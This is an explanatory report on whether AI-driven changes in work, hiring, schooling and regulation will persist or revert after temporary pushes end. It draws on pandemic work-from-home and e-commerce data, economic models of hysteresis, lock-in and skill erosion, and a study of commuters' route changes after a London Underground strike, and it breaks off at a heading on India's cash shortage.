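# Predicting which AI-driven changes in work and institutions will last

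## What it means for a change to persist or revert

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) has changed how people write, program, hire, study and publish, and employers, schools and governments have begun to rewrite their rules in response. Such fast changes do not always last. People may take up a new way of working because an employer orders it or because it is temporarily cheap, then either keep it or drop it when the order or the discount ends. Economists have models of why each happens, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed many habits within weeks in 2020, left a detailed record of both outcomes.

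An office worker might draft reports and emails with a chatbot every day. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs as of August 2026, and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that writing is among the most common uses. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, used a chatbot to cut the cost of customer service but began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Its chief executive conceded that it had relied on the chatbot too much, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026). Recruiting people again does not show that Klarna stopped using the chatbot, so the reversal may have been only partial. Classifying such cases requires definitions of persisting and reverting.

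### Terms

A *practice* is a way of doing something, such as working from home or drafting with AI, whose spread can be measured. A *temporary push* is a pressure that makes people adopt a practice and later weakens or ends, such as a lockdown, an employer's order or an introductory price. A practice *persists* if, after the push has ended, it stays above the level it would have had without the push. It *reverts* if it returns to that level. Many practices *partially persist*, falling from their peak but settling above that level. Economists call an effect that remains after its cause has gone *hysteresis*. In June 2020, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested that the pandemic's effect on work might be an example (Stanford HAI, *How Work Will Change Following the Pandemic*, 2020).

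Two conditions matter most in the definition of persistence. First, the push must have ended, so heavy use of AI in a company that still orders its staff to use it is no evidence of persistence. Second, the outcome must be compared with what would have happened without the push. Nobody can observe that, so analysts must use a baseline instead.

### Three baselines

A change can be measured against three baselines: the level just before the push, which is the simplest; the trend before the push, extended forward; and the peak, which shows how much of a surge has faded. Two American series give very different results depending on the baseline.

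| | Working from home, share of paid days | Online shopping, share of retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 7% (2019) | 11.2% (end of 2019) |
| Peak in 2020 | about 60% | 16.3% |
| Mid-2026 | 26% | 17.1% |
| Earlier trend, extended to mid-2026 | 9–10% | 16.3–17.3% |
| Mid-2026 against the level before | +19 points | +5.9 points |
| Mid-2026 against the trend | +16 to +17 points | −0.2 to +0.8 points |
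| Mid-2026 against the 2020 peak | −34 points | +0.8 points |

The earlier figures for working from home come from *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023), and the latest from *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Working from home has fallen by more than half from its peak but is still nearly four times its 2019 level, so whether it seems to have reverted or persisted depends on the starting point. Using the pre-2020 trend as the baseline instead of the 2019 level makes little difference, because growth was slow before 2020. Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting rise with almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth, and at that pace working from home would have gained only two or three percentage points since 2019.

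Given the trend before the pandemic, Americans probably do about as much of their shopping online as they would have without it. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) gives the online share for each quarter up to early 2026, and the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) adds the second quarter. The share is up by half since the end of 2019, but it had already been climbing steadily for years. A straight line fitted to 2014–2019 reaches 16.3% by mid-2026, and a line fitted to 2018 and 2019 alone reaches 17.3%. The actual figure lies between them, so whether it is slightly above or below the trend depends on which years one uses to draw the line.

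Card payments in other countries show the same pattern. Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022), in *Back to Trend*, studied Mastercard transactions in 47 economies and estimated each economy's trend from 2018 and 2019. On average, the online share of spending was 57% above its 2019 level at the peak and 16% above it in April 2023, when it was only one percentage point above its earlier trend.

Of the three baselines, only the trend is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, as the definition requires. It is also the easiest to get wrong, since extending a line through two good years means assuming that growth would have continued at the same rate. The problem is worse for chatbots. Almost nobody used one at work before late 2022, so there is hardly any earlier trend to extend, yet use would surely have grown even if no employer had required it. A better comparison is with similar workers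 whose employers did not require chatbot use.

### The persistence ratio

A single number can summarise how much of a surge remained. The *persistence ratio* is the lasting rise divided by the peak rise, both measured from the level before the push:

$$\text{persistence ratio} = \frac{\text{lasting level} - \text{level before}}{\text{peak level} - \text{level before}}$$

For working from home in the United States, with rounded figures, this gives (26 − 7) / (60 − 7) = 19/53, so about 36% of the 2020 surge remained six years later. The ratio would be zero if working from home had returned to its 2019 level, and 100% if none of the surge had faded.

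The 36% is approximate. The 2019 figure comes from time-use diaries, which count a day if the person did at least six hours of paid work at home, while the later figures come from an online survey whose questions changed during its first year and a half. Barrero and colleagues also warn that their sample may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. If the true 2019 level, measured the same way as the later figures, were 10%, the ratio would fall to 32%, which would still show partial persistence.

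The formula is more misleading when the earlier trend was strong. For online shopping, it gives 5.9/5.1, or about 116%, even though the pandemic hardly changed the practice in the long run. One remedy is to measure both rises from the trend. Alcedo and colleagues did this for their worldwide average, weighted by spending, and found a gap from the trend of 3.1 percentage points at the peak and 0.6 points in April 2023, so about a fifth remained.

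For most AI practices, nobody can calculate either form of the ratio until use has peaked and the push for it has ended. Daily AI use among US employees was still rising slightly in 2026, from 15% in the second quarter to 16% in August, and many employers were still pushing for more.

### How AI differs from the pandemic

The move to remote work in 2020 was largely compulsory. Distancing mandates and fear of infection sent people home within weeks, and the tools they needed, such as Zoom and Slack, were already on the market. Barrero and colleagues think it mattered a good deal that suppliers, producers and customers all experimented at the same time, because they learned things about remote work that they could hardly have learned separately. Governments then lifted the mandates and death rates fell, so researchers could study a fairly distinct period after the pressure had eased.

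AI adoption is uneven across industries and firms. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and 8% to 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. Firms that embraced remote work early are also adopting AI faster than their peers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*. A firm that tries AI while its customers and suppliers do not learns less from the trial than firms learned from remote work in 2020.

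Some people use chatbots because they like them and others because they have to. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) reported a September 2025 survey by the software vendor AI Resume Builder, in which 58% of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use AI. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact share, but it suggests that compulsion is common and far from universal. Usage figures don't separate willing users from unwilling ones, and the two groups will probably behave differently once nobody is checking whether they use AI.

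The technology also keeps improving. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Fable 5 in March 2026, and OpenAI launched Sol in July. A firm that gives up on AI because a model failed at some task may return a year later when a newer model can do it, so the reversion would be temporary. Improvement can also hide reversion. If an employer drops its order to use AI in the same month that a much better model appears, total use may rise even though the order had no lasting effect.

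### What could still be withdrawn

Several separate pressures support current levels of AI use, and each could weaken on its own. The push behind AI will therefore have no single end date, unlike the push behind remote work, which ended when lockdowns were lifted.

Employers' orders are the most visible pressure to use AI. Google and Meta now count AI use in engineers' performance reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Barth (2026) in *Google, Meta, Amazon, the Companies Making AI Use a Job Requirement*. Such orders produce some use of little value. In *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end*, Nolan (2026) described employees using AI for things as trivial as checking the weather, and reported that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Some of the pressure has already eased. Amazon and Meta scrapped their leaderboards of staff AI use in May 2026,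 according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

Low prices are a less certain case. After ChatGPT appeared, AI companies charged very little and let investors cover the difference, then began to raise prices, according to eNCA's *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills*. That looks like the end of an introductory offer. But the average price American businesses paid per million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill, fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp reported by Roytburg. The fall came partly from customers switching to simpler models and partly from price cuts, including an 80% cut to one OpenAI model. If competition keeps AI cheap after the subsidies stop, low prices were not a temporary push.

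Some changes rest on untested expectations. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) found in a survey of executives that companies have cut staff because of what AI might soon be able to do. But *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in which 69% of firms used AI, yet almost nine in ten executives had so far seen little measurable effect on productivity or employment. Cuts based on a forecast may be reversed if the forecast fails, though models are improving so quickly that some forecasts may simply come true late.

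A change can also revert because people lose permission to use AI, whether or not it helps them. The employment law firm Littler (2026) found that 84% of the employers it surveyed expected changes in AI policy and regulation to affect their business within a year, twice the share of the year before. American states were passing laws on AI while the White House tried to limit those laws. Suppliers also set conditions on use. Nolan reported that JPMorgan withdrew Claude from its Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's licence.

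### The changes to judge

The AI-driven changes in question differ enough that each needs its own test of reversion.

- Personal use at work, such as drafting, research or coding with a chatbot. About 32% of US employees do this at least a few times a week. Reversion would mean going back to unaided work.
- Deployment by firms, where an organisation builds AI into its own systems. Some 49% of US employees say that theirs has done so. A firm can remove such a system while its staff go on using chatbots by themselves.
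- Choice of supplier. ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, but a user who leaves it for Google's Gemini still uses an assistant.
- Job cuts attributed to AI. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 in the United States in 2025, or 4.5% of all layoffs, according to The Washington Times (2026). Reversion would mean filling the same jobs again.
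- Reduced hiring of junior staff. Here the practice is doing without beginners, and since nobody has lost a job, nobody gets rehired. A reversal would show only as a recovery in entry-level posts relative to other hiring.
- Exams and coursework, where a school that moved essays into supervised rooms could later move them out again.
- Recruitment, in which applicants write with AI and employers screen with it.
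- Publishing, including what journals and publishers accept and what they require authors to disclose.
- Regulation. A law stays in force until it expires or a legislature repeals it, so it can outlive the worry that produced it.

A change can also end without reverting when another change replaces it. In May 2026 Microsoft began cancelling most of its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and moved the engineers in one large division to GitHub Copilot CLI, a rival AI tool, according to PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley's Biggest Spenders*. Use of Claude Code there collapsed within weeks, but programming with AI continued without a break. Whether a practice lasted therefore depends on how broadly one defines it, and it is safest to choose the definition before looking at the figures.

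Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot, but it withdrew the plan and let the employees keep their jobs, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. This was a full reversion, but the research firm Forrester expects many other cut jobs to return offshore or at lower pay, as *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports. A headcount would show both as a return to the old arrangement, although in the second case the original workers may have permanently lost their jobs or part of their wages.

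## Economic models of why a temporary push can have lasting effects

Once the pressure to use AI has gone, a firm that switched because of it faces a different choice from a firm that never switched. It has already paid for the change, its staff have learned new routines and perhaps forgotten old ones, and its customers may have adjusted too. Any of these differences can keep a practice going. Economists have mostly modelled them one at a time. The models make different predictions about who keeps a practice and how long a push must last, so evidence from past shocks can help distinguish between them.

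### Switching costs

The simplest model has one firm and two one-off costs. Adopting a practice costs $k$ and going back costs $s$. The firm discounts the future at a yearly rate $r$, the return it could earn on its money elsewhere, so a steady gain of $G$ dollars a year for ever is worth $G/r$ today. Without outside pressure, the firm adopts only if $G/r > k$, or

$$G > rk$$

Once it has adopted, the firm cannot get $k$ back, so $k$ drops out of the decision. If the practice loses $L$ dollars a year, going back saves $L/r$ and costs $s$. The firm goes back only if

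$$L > rs$$

Suppose a customer-service system costs $200,000 to install and $150,000 to remove, because the firm would have to recruit and train people again. At a discount rate of 10%, the firm adopts the system on its own only if it would gain more than $20,000 a year, and removes it only if keeping it would lose more than $15,000 a year. Between these limits, the firm stays with whatever it is already doing.

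| Yearly result of the system | Firm that nobody pushed | Firm after a push has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of $25,000 | Adopts | Keeps it |
| Gain of $5,000 | Does not adopt | Keeps it |
| Loss of $10,000 | Does not adopt | Keeps it |
| Loss of $18,000 | Does not adopt | Goes back |

Only the two middle rows show persistence. The firm gaining $25,000 would have adopted anyway, so the push only made it adopt sooner. The firm losing $10,000 a year keeps a system it should never have bought, so a practice can last even when it isn't worthwhile.

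The cost of going back also changes over time. If $100,000 of the $150,000 is a penalty for breaking a three-year software contract, the penalty disappears when the contract ends, and the largest loss the firm will tolerate drops from $15,000 a year to $5,000. The firm losing $10,000 a year then switches back. A researcher who visited it six months after the push would have recorded a lasting change. Leases, licences and equipment have the same effect, so this model predicts that firms will revert late and in bunches.

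For one person with a chatbot subscription, both switching costs are a few dollars, so the range of conditions in which history matters is very narrow. Switching costs therefore explain little about whether individuals keep drafting with AI. They matter much more for a company that has laid off a department.

This assumes that the firm knows what the practice is worth. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms hesitate longer than standard theory implies. They wait to invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, and they stay in business through long periods of operating losses. Dixit explained this by treating a costly investment like a financial option. Acting now gives up the chance to act later with better information, and that chance has value.

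A small extension of the example shows the size of the effect. In one year the firm will learn whether the yearly result will be $20,000 better or $20,000 worse from then on, with equal odds. In thousands of dollars, adopting today is worth $10G - 200$. Waiting lets the firm adopt only after good news, which is worth

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{10(G + 20) - 200}{1.1}$$

The two are equal when $G$ is about 36.7, so a firm that would have adopted for $20,000 a year now waits for nearly $37,000. The firm will also tolerate a loss of about $31,700 before going back, up from $15,000, because the loss may shrink and going back would then have wasted $150,000. The zone almost doubles in width, from $35,000 to about $68,000.

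Few firms can predict how much AI will be worth to them in a year. Under this model, they would be slow to adopt it without a push and slow to give it up once they have adopted it. Some would drop it only after disappointing results, which may come long after the push has ended.

### Complementary investment

Buying an AI tool often costs a firm less than reorganising its work around the tool. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled manufacturing practices that are most profitable in combination, such as flexible machinery with short production runs and low inventories. In an extreme case, the practices are profitable only together. For example, AI alone could lose a firm $5,000 a year and reorganising alone could lose it $10,000, while the two together could gain it $40,000. A firm that tried one change at a time would see a loss and stop. A firm that had made both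 changes because of a temporary push would lose $45,000 a year by undoing the reorganisation, or $50,000 by dropping AI.

A push has to last long enough for this to happen. If a finished reorganisation is worth $140,000 to a firm and takes four stages at $50,000 each, the firm wouldn't begin it unprompted, because the total cost is $200,000. If the push ends after one stage, finishing would cost another $150,000, so the firm abandons the work. If the push ends after two stages, finishing costs only $100,000 more, so the firm pays for the rest itself.

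Statistics understate productivity while firms are reorganising and overstate it later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the *productivity J-curve*. A firm of 100 people that produces $10 million a year might move five of them to redesigning its work. Output falls to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5% because the accounts do not record a better way of working as an asset. If the redesign later lifts output to $10.8 million with the same 100 people, measured productivity is 8% above its original level, with no recorded investment to explain the gain.

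The J-curve is a reason not to judge AI by its first results, but it can also be used to excuse failing projects, because a project that will never succeed produces the same early dip. The survey in which almost nine in ten executives saw little measurable effect from AI is consistent with either delayed gains or failure. Data on spending on reorganisation would help to distinguish the two. Where staff use AI heavily but nobody has redesigned any work, the J-curve gives no reason to expect a later rise.

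Sometimes the complementary change has to come from many people at once. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors whose hospital introduces software that transcribes consultations. A doctor can use it only to save time on notes, which is partial adoption, or reorganize the working day around it and see more patients, which is genuine adoption. Genuine adoption is unpleasant while the booking system and the clerks still follow the old timetable, and the large benefits come only when enough doctors have changed how they work.

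In the model, doctors copy colleagues who are doing better. A doctor earns $b_P - c_P$ from partial adoption, the private benefit less the cost. Genuine adoption earns $b_G - c_G$ plus a share of the hospital-wide benefit, and that benefit climbs steeply around a threshold. The tipping point is where the share just covers the extra trouble:

$$\text{doctor's share of the benefit} = (c_G - c_P) + (b_P - b_G)$$

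As an invented example, suppose partial adoption costs a doctor 1 and brings 3, while genuine adoption costs 5 and brings 2. Genuine adoption then costs 4 more and brings 1 less, which leaves a gap of 5 to cover. If a doctor's share of the benefit would be 10 once everyone had changed, half of the full benefit covers the gap, and the benefit reaches half at the threshold. Suppose also that the threshold is 60% effective adoption and that each partial adopter counts as a fifth of a genuine one. The tipping point then comes when half the doctors have changed genuinely, since 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Below that point, doctors drift back to using the software for notes alone.

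In Ercole's model, the cost of genuine adoption falls while the clinic is above the threshold and never rises. A push must therefore exceed a minimum length to succeed, but a failed push that crossed the threshold still makes the next one easier. The second result depends on the assumption that clinics do not relearn their old timetables, which seems optimistic for a hospital with high staff turnover. Ercole also finds that lost trust can cancel the benefit, because doctors who expect management to keep the gains have less reason to change.

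The tool can therefore outlast the reorganisation. After a failed push, doctors still have the software and still like using it for their notes, so a survey of AI use would show full persistence even though the clinic had gone back to its old way of running.

### Network effects and the dispute over lock-in

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that when a product becomes more valuable to each buyer as more people use it, the same product can succeed or fail depending on whether buyers expect others to use it. Railways are an old example. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on EH.net, new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers preferred another, and existing lines were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too.

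A tipping point is easy to calculate. Let $n$ be the share of people using a new practice. The new practice pays each of its users $10n$ and the old one pays $2 + 10(1 - n)$. They pay the same when

$$10n = 12 - 10n, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 0.6$$

A push that lifts the share to 70% makes the new practice worth 7 and the old one 5. People stay when the push ends, others join them, and the share climbs to 100%. If the push reaches only 50%, the new practice is worth 5 and the old one 7, so the share falls back to zero. The length of the push matters only because the share may take time to pass 60%.

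Real groups seldom tip so neatly, because people differ. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, recounts how Thomas Schelling gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins. Suppose ten colleagues have access to an AI note-taker. One uses it regardless, two will join once two people use it, and the rest have thresholds of three, four and so on, up to nine. Use stops at one person. If a manager orders one of the two to try it for a month, two people are using it, so the other joins, and soon all ten have. When the order lapses, each of them sees nine colleagues using it and carries on. A month-long order to one person has had a large and lasting effect, which nobody could have predicted from the group's average enthusiasm.

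In the 70% case, everyone ends up earning 10, although everyone earned 12 under the old practice. Brian Arthur argued that markets can settle on inferior technologies in this way. In Hila's summary, an inferior product that most people already use can serve a user better than a superior rival, because of learning, network effects and economies of scale. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it. He also repeated a claim that retraining on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

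Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that such stories conflate three claims. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people could have reached a better outcome with what they knew but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but regard the third as rare, because a known loss gives somebody a reason to remove it. In the example, anyone who could move everyone back at an annualized cost of less than 2 per person could charge for doing so. If the move costs more than that, going back is not a feasible improvement, and staying put is efficient. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, and noted that less is known outside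 them.

Their objection applies only to harmful lock-in, not to persistence in general. It also suggests that harm is most likely where nobody can make everyone switch at once. A manager can order a whole company back to the old practice on the same day. Nobody can do that for job applicants who all write with AI because the other applicants do, or for thousands of journals and their authors, so a bad arrangement could last longer in those cases.

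### Learning from trial, and habit

People also keep a practice because they learned from the push that they liked it. Someone might have to spend $1,000 to try a new way of working that they think has a 15% chance of being worth $500 a year to them, or $5,000 in total at a 10% discount rate. They expect the trial to be worth 0.15 × $5,000 = $750, less than the $1,000 they would spend, so they never make it. If an employer orders a group of such people to try it and 40% benefit, that 40% will keep it after the order ends.

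On this account, a temporary push has lasting effects only if people had been too pessimistic about the practice, or if trying it had been too expensive to risk. People who already knew the practice stop as soon as they can. Longer exposure helps only until people have formed an opinion of the practice.

Trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, so most people who would like one can find that out on their own, and they learn less from being ordered to use one by an employer. Trying an AI system across a whole company is expensive, so a company could learn much more from a forced trial. What people learn from a trial can also become outdated as models improve.

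Repeating a practice makes it easier to continue, even if the person learns nothing new about it and whatever they think of it. Suppose habit strength $h$ starts at zero and closes a tenth of its remaining distance to 1 in each week of use, so that after $t$ weeks it is $1 - 0.9^t$. Someone who finds the practice mildly unpleasant, with a payoff of $-2$, but gets $5h$ from familiarity will continue if $h$ is above 0.4, which takes five weeks. They will therefore stop when a four-week order ends but continue after a six-week order, and their habit will keep strengthening with use. Habits depend on a stable setting, though, so a new job or a change of software can end one long after the push.

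### Skill erosion

In the models so far, people can still return to the old practice. AI may differ from earlier tools if people who rely on it lose the ability to work without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) includes this loss of skill in a model of many workers who imitate one another.

The first step sets what each worker earns. Without AI, a worker earns $q$, their own skill level, which runs from 0 for no skill to 1 for an expert. With AI, every worker earns the same fixed amount $b$.

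The second step makes skill depend on practice:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \lambda(1 - q) \ \text{ without AI}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -\lambda q \ \text{ with AI}$$

Practice closes the gap to expertise at rate $\lambda$, and relying on AI erodes skill at the same rate. In Lambiotte's illustration, workers reconsider their use of AI about once a week, and skills adapt over about five weeks. At that rate, an expert who starts relying on AI has 37% of their skill left after five weeks and 14% after ten.

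In the third step, a worker who reconsiders looks at one randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the worker copies them with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}(\text{colleague's earnings} - \text{own earnings})$$

with $\beta$ set at 0.8. Workers see what the colleague earns now. They do not ask what they would earn themselves after switching, which turns out to matter a great deal.

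In a population of experts, everyone earns 1, so AI spreads only if $b$ is above 1. In a population that has long relied on AI, nobody has any skill left. A lone worker who gives up AI starts at zero skill and improves, but after about two weeks on average copies someone else and returns to using it. Working without AI spreads only if the worker's average skill over that time exceeds $b$. With Lambiotte's numbers, the two are equal when $b$ is 0.32. If $b$ is between 0.32 and 1, each population keeps working the way it already does.

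Lambiotte tests a temporary push by starting with experts and setting $b$ at 0.6, where AI is clearly worse than expert work. Random switching in 2% of decisions keeps a few AI users around for others to copy, and narrows the zone to between 0.48 and 0.82. Then $b$ rises to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later falls back to 0.6. After 15 weeks of the higher benefit, every simulated population returned to working without AI. After 16 weeks, 30% stayed with AI, and after 17 weeks all of them did. People in the populations that stayed with AI ended up earning about 0.6 each, down from about 1.

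The speeds of losing and regaining skill have separate effects. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, so a population goes back more readily. The speed of skill loss doesn't change that point, but it affects how long the push must last, from about 37 weeks when skills fade slowly to 11 when they fade fast. Who still has the skill also matters. Lambiotte finds that skill held by people who work without AI contributes about three times as much to a return as skill held by AI users, whose skill is eroding. Two professions with the same AI use and average ability could therefore end up in opposite states.

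The credibility of these results depends on the model's assumptions, and Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data. The weakest assumption is probably that workers do not look ahead. At $b = 0.6$, a worker with no skill who gave up AI would earn less than before for four and a half weeks, make up the lost income by about week eleven, and be permanently better off after that. A worker who could see three months ahead would therefore give up AI, and an employer who did this calculation would make the same choice. The trap is more plausible for skills that take years to rebuild, where the early losses are too large for most people to bear.

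The model also lets unaided skill fall to zero. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) study a similar model with a floor below which skill cannot fall, and a penalty for AI work that grows as more people use AI and their output becomes alike. In their main example, which has no floor, use jumps when the benefit of AI rises to 0.925 and collapses only when it falls to 0.325. Without random switching, their formula puts the jump at 1 and the collapse at 0.25 plus the floor. The gap between the two is 0.75 if people can lose all their skill, 0.25 if they always keep half, and zero if they keep three-quarters. People who learned to write or program years before chatbots existed may well keep that much, but beginners who never learned have no such floor.

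Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, finds a similar trap through a different mechanism. In this model, exploring maintains workers' ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and AI reduces how much they explore. The trap appears only if ability becomes harder to rebuild as it declines, for instance because mentors have left. In Battu's example, ability starts near 95% of its maximum, and the model's equations imply that it must fall below about 5% before removing AI fails to restore it. The result reverses if AI leads people to explore more, as might happen with a tool that asks for the user's own diagnosis before giving an answer.

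So skill erosion can make temporary AI use permanent, but only if people lose most of an ability, rebuild it slowly and do not plan ahead. A later section describes experiments that take AI away from people to measure how much ability they have lost.

### When the technology keeps improving

AI use can last even if all the costs above are small, provided AI becomes the better choice. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) proves a version of this for a firm that assigns each task in whichever way costs least, counting the cost of errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. If human costs stay fixed, AI's costs never rise and switching is nearly free, then once giving a task wholly to AI is the best choice, it remains so. This result does not depend on the firm's history. A price rise or an expensive lawsuit would violate the condition that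 AI's costs never rise.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length, largely on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace at which it grows tenfold in a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

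The growth rate of the task lengths AI can handle is better established than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures for AI use inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths in real work and in the tests were both growing at METR's pace, real work would trail the tests by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay would be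 longer. Even so, a firm that gave up on AI in 2025 based that decision on much weaker tools than today's.

The firm in the earlier example pays $200,000 to adopt and $150,000 to go back. Its system loses $20,000 this year, but better models improve the result by $15,000 a year, to a loss of $5,000, then a gain of $10,000, then a gain of $25,000. If the firm judges only by this year's figures, it goes back now, because its loss exceeds the $15,000 threshold for going back. Three years later it adopts again without any push, because the gain exceeds the $20,000 threshold for adopting. The two switches cost it $350,000. If it had waited, it would have lost $25,000 over two years and then begun to profit.

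Firms that expect improvement should therefore be less likely to revert. Improvement can also delay adoption, because today's system soon becomes obsolete. If a firm must replace the system after three years, it has only three years to earn back the $200,000, so it needs a gain of about $80,000 a year instead of $20,000. A firm that a push has already equipped would keep using the system despite a loss of up to about $60,000 a year until the system needed replacing, and would then decide again whether to buy one.

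People also respond to improvement with a delay. When Lambiotte raises the benefit of AI in the model from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years, use passes one half only when the benefit reaches 1.11, after AI has overtaken expert work. So low use of a fast-improving tool is weak evidence that it is not yet worth using.

Once AI is good enough for everyone to adopt it unprompted, an employer's earlier order to use AI no longer affects who uses it. The order only brought adoption forward, as the pandemic seems to have done for online shopping in the United States.

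### What each mechanism predicts

Several mechanisms can operate in the same firm. They differ most clearly in the timing of reversion.

| Mechanism | Who keeps the practice | Does longer exposure matter? | When reversion would come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Firms with a small gain or a bearable loss | Only if going back becomes more expensive with time | When a lease, contract or system needs renewing |
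| Uncertainty | Firms that cannot yet tell what the practice is worth | Little, unless it brings information | When clear results arrive and disappoint |
| Complementary investment | Firms that reorganised around the practice | Yes, until the remaining cost is below the benefit | Soon after the push, where the reorganisation is unfinished |
| Network effects | Whole groups that passed the tipping point | Only until the group passes it | Soon after the push, for groups below the tipping point |
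| Learning from trial | People who had underestimated the practice | Only until they know what it is worth | As soon as they are free to stop |
| Habit | Frequent users in a stable setting | Yes, over the first weeks or months | After a change of job, software or routine |
| Skill erosion | People who lost the unaided skill or never had it | Yes, strongly | Only if AI gets much worse or dearer, or training rebuilds the skill |
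| Improving technology | In time, everyone for whom the practice comes to pay | No | Early, after a poor first version, and then only for a while |

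## What earlier strikes, cash shortages and subsidies left behind

To test these models, researchers need a push with a known end and a comparison group that it affected less or not at all. Strikes, cash shortages and temporary payments sometimes provide both.

### A two-day strike on the London Underground

London Underground staff went on strike on the evening of 4 February 2014. Over the next two days, 171 of the network's 270 stations closed for at least part of the time, but all were open again on the morning of 7 February. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to find out who went back to their old journey. The records show where and when each cardholder entered and left the network, but not where they changed trains.

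The study followed 18,113 commuters who travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day from 19 January to 15 February, and on at least one strike day. The sharpest test uses the 6,946 who had made exactly the same journey every working morning before the strike. On Friday 14 February, a week after normal service resumed, the share travelling between different stations was 5.4 percentage points higher among people who had changed their journey during the strike than among people who had not. During the strike this gap was 100 points, because the groups were defined by whether people changed their journey, so the persistence ratio is about 5%.

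That figure may be too high. Some people chose to change their journey during the strike. They may have been more flexible or have just changed jobs, which would make them more likely to travel differently afterwards anyway. Commuters did not choose which stations closed, so comparing those whose usual station closed with everyone else avoids this problem. That comparison gives a gap of 2.6 points, which is probably too low because some people in the comparison group also had to find a new route when the station where they changed trains closed.

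A further check suggests that both errors are real. The two measures are closer together among commuters who used only one line, and so rarely changed trains. For this group, the chance of making the usual journey fell by 4.1 percentage points on one measure and 2.1 on the other, compared with 5.7 and 0.9 in the full sample. Larcom and colleagues prefer the higher figure of about one in 20, but the true share probably lies between that and one in 40.

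Learning from trial is the remaining explanation for why some commuters kept their new routes, because two days is too short to form a habit, nobody had to invest anything, and a route does not become more useful as more people use it. The study found two signs of such learning. Disrupted commuters were generally less likely to resume their old journey if the Underground map, which distorts distances more in some areas than in others, was misleading around their usual stations. Those who had been using slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, although the sample for this test was small. One person who commuted from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two stations afterwards, and then settled on Elverson Road.

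Disrupted commuters' trips became about 1% shorter on average, which saved 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. If all of that saving came from the one in 20 who switched, each of them saved more than six minutes a trip, so part of it may have another source. Disrupted commuters had lost about 18 minutes each over the two days of the strike. At 40 seconds a day, they would make up that time in 27 working days.

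The commuters seem not to have looked for a better route before the strike because they were too pessimistic about the alternatives. Larcom and colleagues calculate that if the time saving lasted four years, not trying another route made sense only if a one-day trial cost more than £380. This values the time saved at more than £30 an hour, which is generous, but even a third of £380 would be a lot for one morning's experiment. The four years are an assumption, however, as the records end six working days after the strike.

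### India's cash shortage

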